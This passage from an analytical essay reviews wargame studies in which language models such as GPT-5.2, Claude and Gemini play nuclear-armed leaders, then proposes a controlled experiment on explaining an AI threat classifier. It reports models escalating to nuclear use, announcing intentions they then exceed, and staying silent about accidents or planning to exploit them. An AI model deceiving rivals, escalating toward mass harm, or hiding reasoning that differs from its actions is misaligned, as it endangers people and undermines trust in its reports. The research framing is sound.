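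The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability* (2025) describes a later exercise, a structured discussion among more than 60 officials, technical experts and civil-society representatives at a workshop in Washington on 10 April 2025. They discussed four imagined futures, which differ in how far states have put AI into nuclear command systems and how far they have agreed on rules for it. In the "AI Stability Zone", states follow principles of transparency and AI reduces false alarms. In the "AI Arms Race", states have made deliberate vagueness about AI part of nuclear deterrence, and wrong threat classifications can cause escalation before people intervene.

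These outcomes aren't evidence that transparency calms rivals, because the organisers wrote them into the scenarios and asked participants not to "fight the scenario". The Institute for Security and Technology published scenarios and discussion questions, including one about false positives and over-reliance, but no results. Researchers could adapt the scenarios for a controlled game.

### Language models as national leaders

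Language models cost little to use as players in crisis games, and they give written reasons for their moves. Their behaviour is also worth studying because systems such as Maven already include them. But how a model plays a leader is poor evidence of how a human leader would react to a rival's AI.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), an early study, tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, by having copies of each run eight countries for 14 simulated days. All five escalated at first, even when the scenario began without a conflict, and none de-escalated significantly over the two weeks. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 chose nuclear actions about 0.2% of the time in that scenario, and GPT-4 and Claude 2 never did. A version of GPT-4 without safety training chose them about 7% of the time.

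The models had to write private reasoning before each move. Before one full nuclear attack, GPT-3.5 wrote that it aimed to neutralise a neighbour's new nuclear weapons. An observer could understand that reason, but it would hardly have reassured the neighbour. The base version of GPT-4 once gave little more reason than "We have it! Let's use it."

These models are now long out of date, but other researchers have reused the game. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, ran it with a single small model, Mistral 7B, and tried two simple ways to reduce escalation. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is, cut the average escalation score by 48%, from 6.37 to 3.33. Telling the model to consider de-escalation in its private reasoning cut the score by 57%, to 2.76.

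The written reasoning may have guided the model's actions, or the instruction may have influenced them directly, since it contained the word "de-escalation". To separate the two effects, researchers could keep the instruction the same and edit the reasoning, as Jia and Mu did with maths problems.

The result also shows that a rival might learn little from knowing which model a government uses. Elbaum and Panter added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800, so an intelligence service could identify the right model and still badly misjudge how it would behave. They ran each setting only ten times, though, and didn't measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a model that gave way to every threat would score well in this game even though it would be useless for deterrence.

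### Whether signals and reasons matched actions

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, designed a simulation that records each side's announcements separately from its actions. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the crisis, predicted its rival's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ran from surrender to strategic nuclear war. Both sides moved at once, and neither saw the other's announcement until the following turn, so an announcement could affect a side's reputation but not the rival's move that turn.

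At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and no model ever chose any of the eight available concessions.

Payne scored each option from −95 to 1,000, hid the scores from the models, and counted an action as matching the signal if the two scores were within 50 points of each other.

| Model | Action matched signal | Action went further | Action fell short |
|---|---|---|---|
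| GPT-5.2 | 75.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.7% | 17.8% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 24.2% | 25.8% |

Claude's signals matched its mild actions far more often than its extreme ones. They matched 84% of its actions below 200 points, but only 27% of those between 200 and 500 and 40% of those above 500. When signals and actions differed at the higher levels, Claude nearly always went further than it had announced. Payne interprets this as a strategy of building trust when little was at stake and exploiting it later.

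The scoring may account for part of this pattern, because the milder options are close together in points and the nuclear ones are far apart. Under the 50-point rule, a model that announced artillery exchanges (60 points) and started an all-out conventional war (100) would count as honest, but one that announced a nuclear threat (350) and carried out a tactical nuclear strike (450), the next option up, would not. Sorting turns by how extreme the action was also makes overshooting look more common at the top, because few signals could have been higher than the action. Counting steps on the ladder instead of points would be a fairer test.

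The match between private reasons and actions is harder to judge. Claude wrote that it would threaten strategic nuclear war without fighting one, and it never went beyond the threat. But in another game it wrote that it might be underestimating the risks of escalation, then threatened strategic nuclear war that same turn. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 often described its worsening position accurately but kept up the restraint that was losing it the game. Each model wrote its assessment before choosing an action, so it did not make up those reasons afterwards. But the tests of written reasoning found that text written before an answer may not be what produced it.

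A model's record in one kind of crisis could also mislead its rivals in another. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against the other two models, but won six of eight when the game had a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Near the end of one game with a deadline, Gemini treated its threats as a bluff and lost. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, so they may not be the whole cause, but GPT-5.2's record in open-ended games was still a poor guide to how it played with a deadline.

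### Accidents that nobody explained

The same simulation also included accidents. Whenever a model chose an action at the level of nuclear signalling or above, the software had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with one up to three steps more extreme. Only the side whose action was replaced learned that it was an accident.

In one game, GPT-5.2 announced a campaign of tactical nuclear strikes (725 points) and then chose that action. Its private reasoning described the strikes as limited to military targets, but an accident turned them into an attack on the rival's capital and cities (1,000 points). A rival comparing the announcement with the result would have concluded that GPT-5.2 had lied. Publishing the reasoning without mentioning the accident would have looked like another lie, because the reasoning described the strikes GPT-5.2 chose and not the attack that occurred.

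Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games, on 46 turns. The models' instructions prompted them to consider telling the rival that an escalation had been unintended, but Payne found that none ever did. Rivals generally treated the accidents as deliberate. Some models planned to benefit from the confusion. Gemini, for example, wrote that an accident had probably made it look more willing to take risks than it was, and that it would use this impression to secure its gains.

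The models' silence about accidents may have been sensible, since rivals would have had little reason to believe an admission. But because no model disclosed an accident, the games provide no evidence about whether disclosure would have calmed anyone. Rivals de-escalated after only 27% of conditional threats, but this doesn't show that the threats failed, because we don't know how often rivals de-escalated when there was no threat.

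The simulation also didn't test reactions to a rival's AI. The briefings described both leaders as people, one a young Harvard-educated president and the other an unpredictable party veteran, and gave the models no reason to suspect that software had shaped a rival's decisions. Payne acknowledges that twenty-one games are too few for firm conclusions.

### The missing experiment

None of these games varied whether a rival gave reasons for its AI's actions. An experiment could do this with the island case. Players would lead the opponent's government, whose patrol plane has lost its radio. The defender's fighters have just intercepted the plane and locked their radar on to it. All players would know the same facts about the defender's AI and see the same fighters, but each would get one of four messages at random.

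| Condition | What the defender sends |
|---|---|
| Reasons withheld | Confirmation that the fighters launched after an AI rating |
| Assurance only | The same, plus a statement that the launch was a mistake and the fighters will turn back at 24 miles |
| True reasons | The assurance, plus the descent and radio silence that produced the high score |
| Fake reasons | The same text as the true reasons, but the score was low and officers wanted a pretext |

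An apology might calm people whether or not it comes with reasons. Without the assurance-only message, researchers could mistake the effect of apologising for the effect of explaining the classifier.

Players should know that some explanations are fake, since real leaders would suspect this. They also need a way to check, because they can't respond differently to true and fake explanations that look identical. For example, they could ask a neutral laboratory to run the radar track through the classifier again, which would take a turn while the fighters stay in the air. If the explanation were fake, the laboratory would report a low score. The researchers could then see whether players use the check, and whether they still trust true explanations when there is no time for it.

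The researchers should record how likely players think it is that the launch was deliberate, both before and after the message, and how severely they respond. They should also have the players plan another flight, because the first response won't show how players use what the explanation taught them. Half of the players could have secret orders to get an aircraft inside the 24-mile limit. If the reasons calm the peaceful players but teach the others to get inside by answering the radio and flying level, the explanation has reduced the risk of retaliation but increased the risk of an incursion.

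The sample would have to be much larger than CSIS's. Suppose 60% of players retaliate when the defender withholds its reasons. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 40%, researchers would need about 100 independent decisions for each message, or 400 in all. If players decided in teams of five, that would take 2,000 people. Large games are possible. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) used a wargame about cyber and nuclear weapons with 580 players. It was designed to test whether uncertainty about technology leads to pre-emption or to restraint, and whether certainty leads to aggressive attacks on a rival's nuclear forces. This experiment should test the last possibility too, because an opponent that understands the defender's classifier well may feel confident enough to attack it.

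In a trial run, language models could play the game thousands of times to expose confusing messages or a laboratory check that nobody uses. It would be a mistake to treat their choices as a forecast of what officials would do. An article in War on the Rocks argues for running wargames at scale, like scientific experiments, but it also calls for calibrating any AI players and describes wargame data as fundamentally human. In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 and Claude behaved very differently in the same crisis, so the results might depend on the choice of model. Researchers could give the same four messages to models and to experienced officials, and use the models for further games only if the two groups responded similarly.
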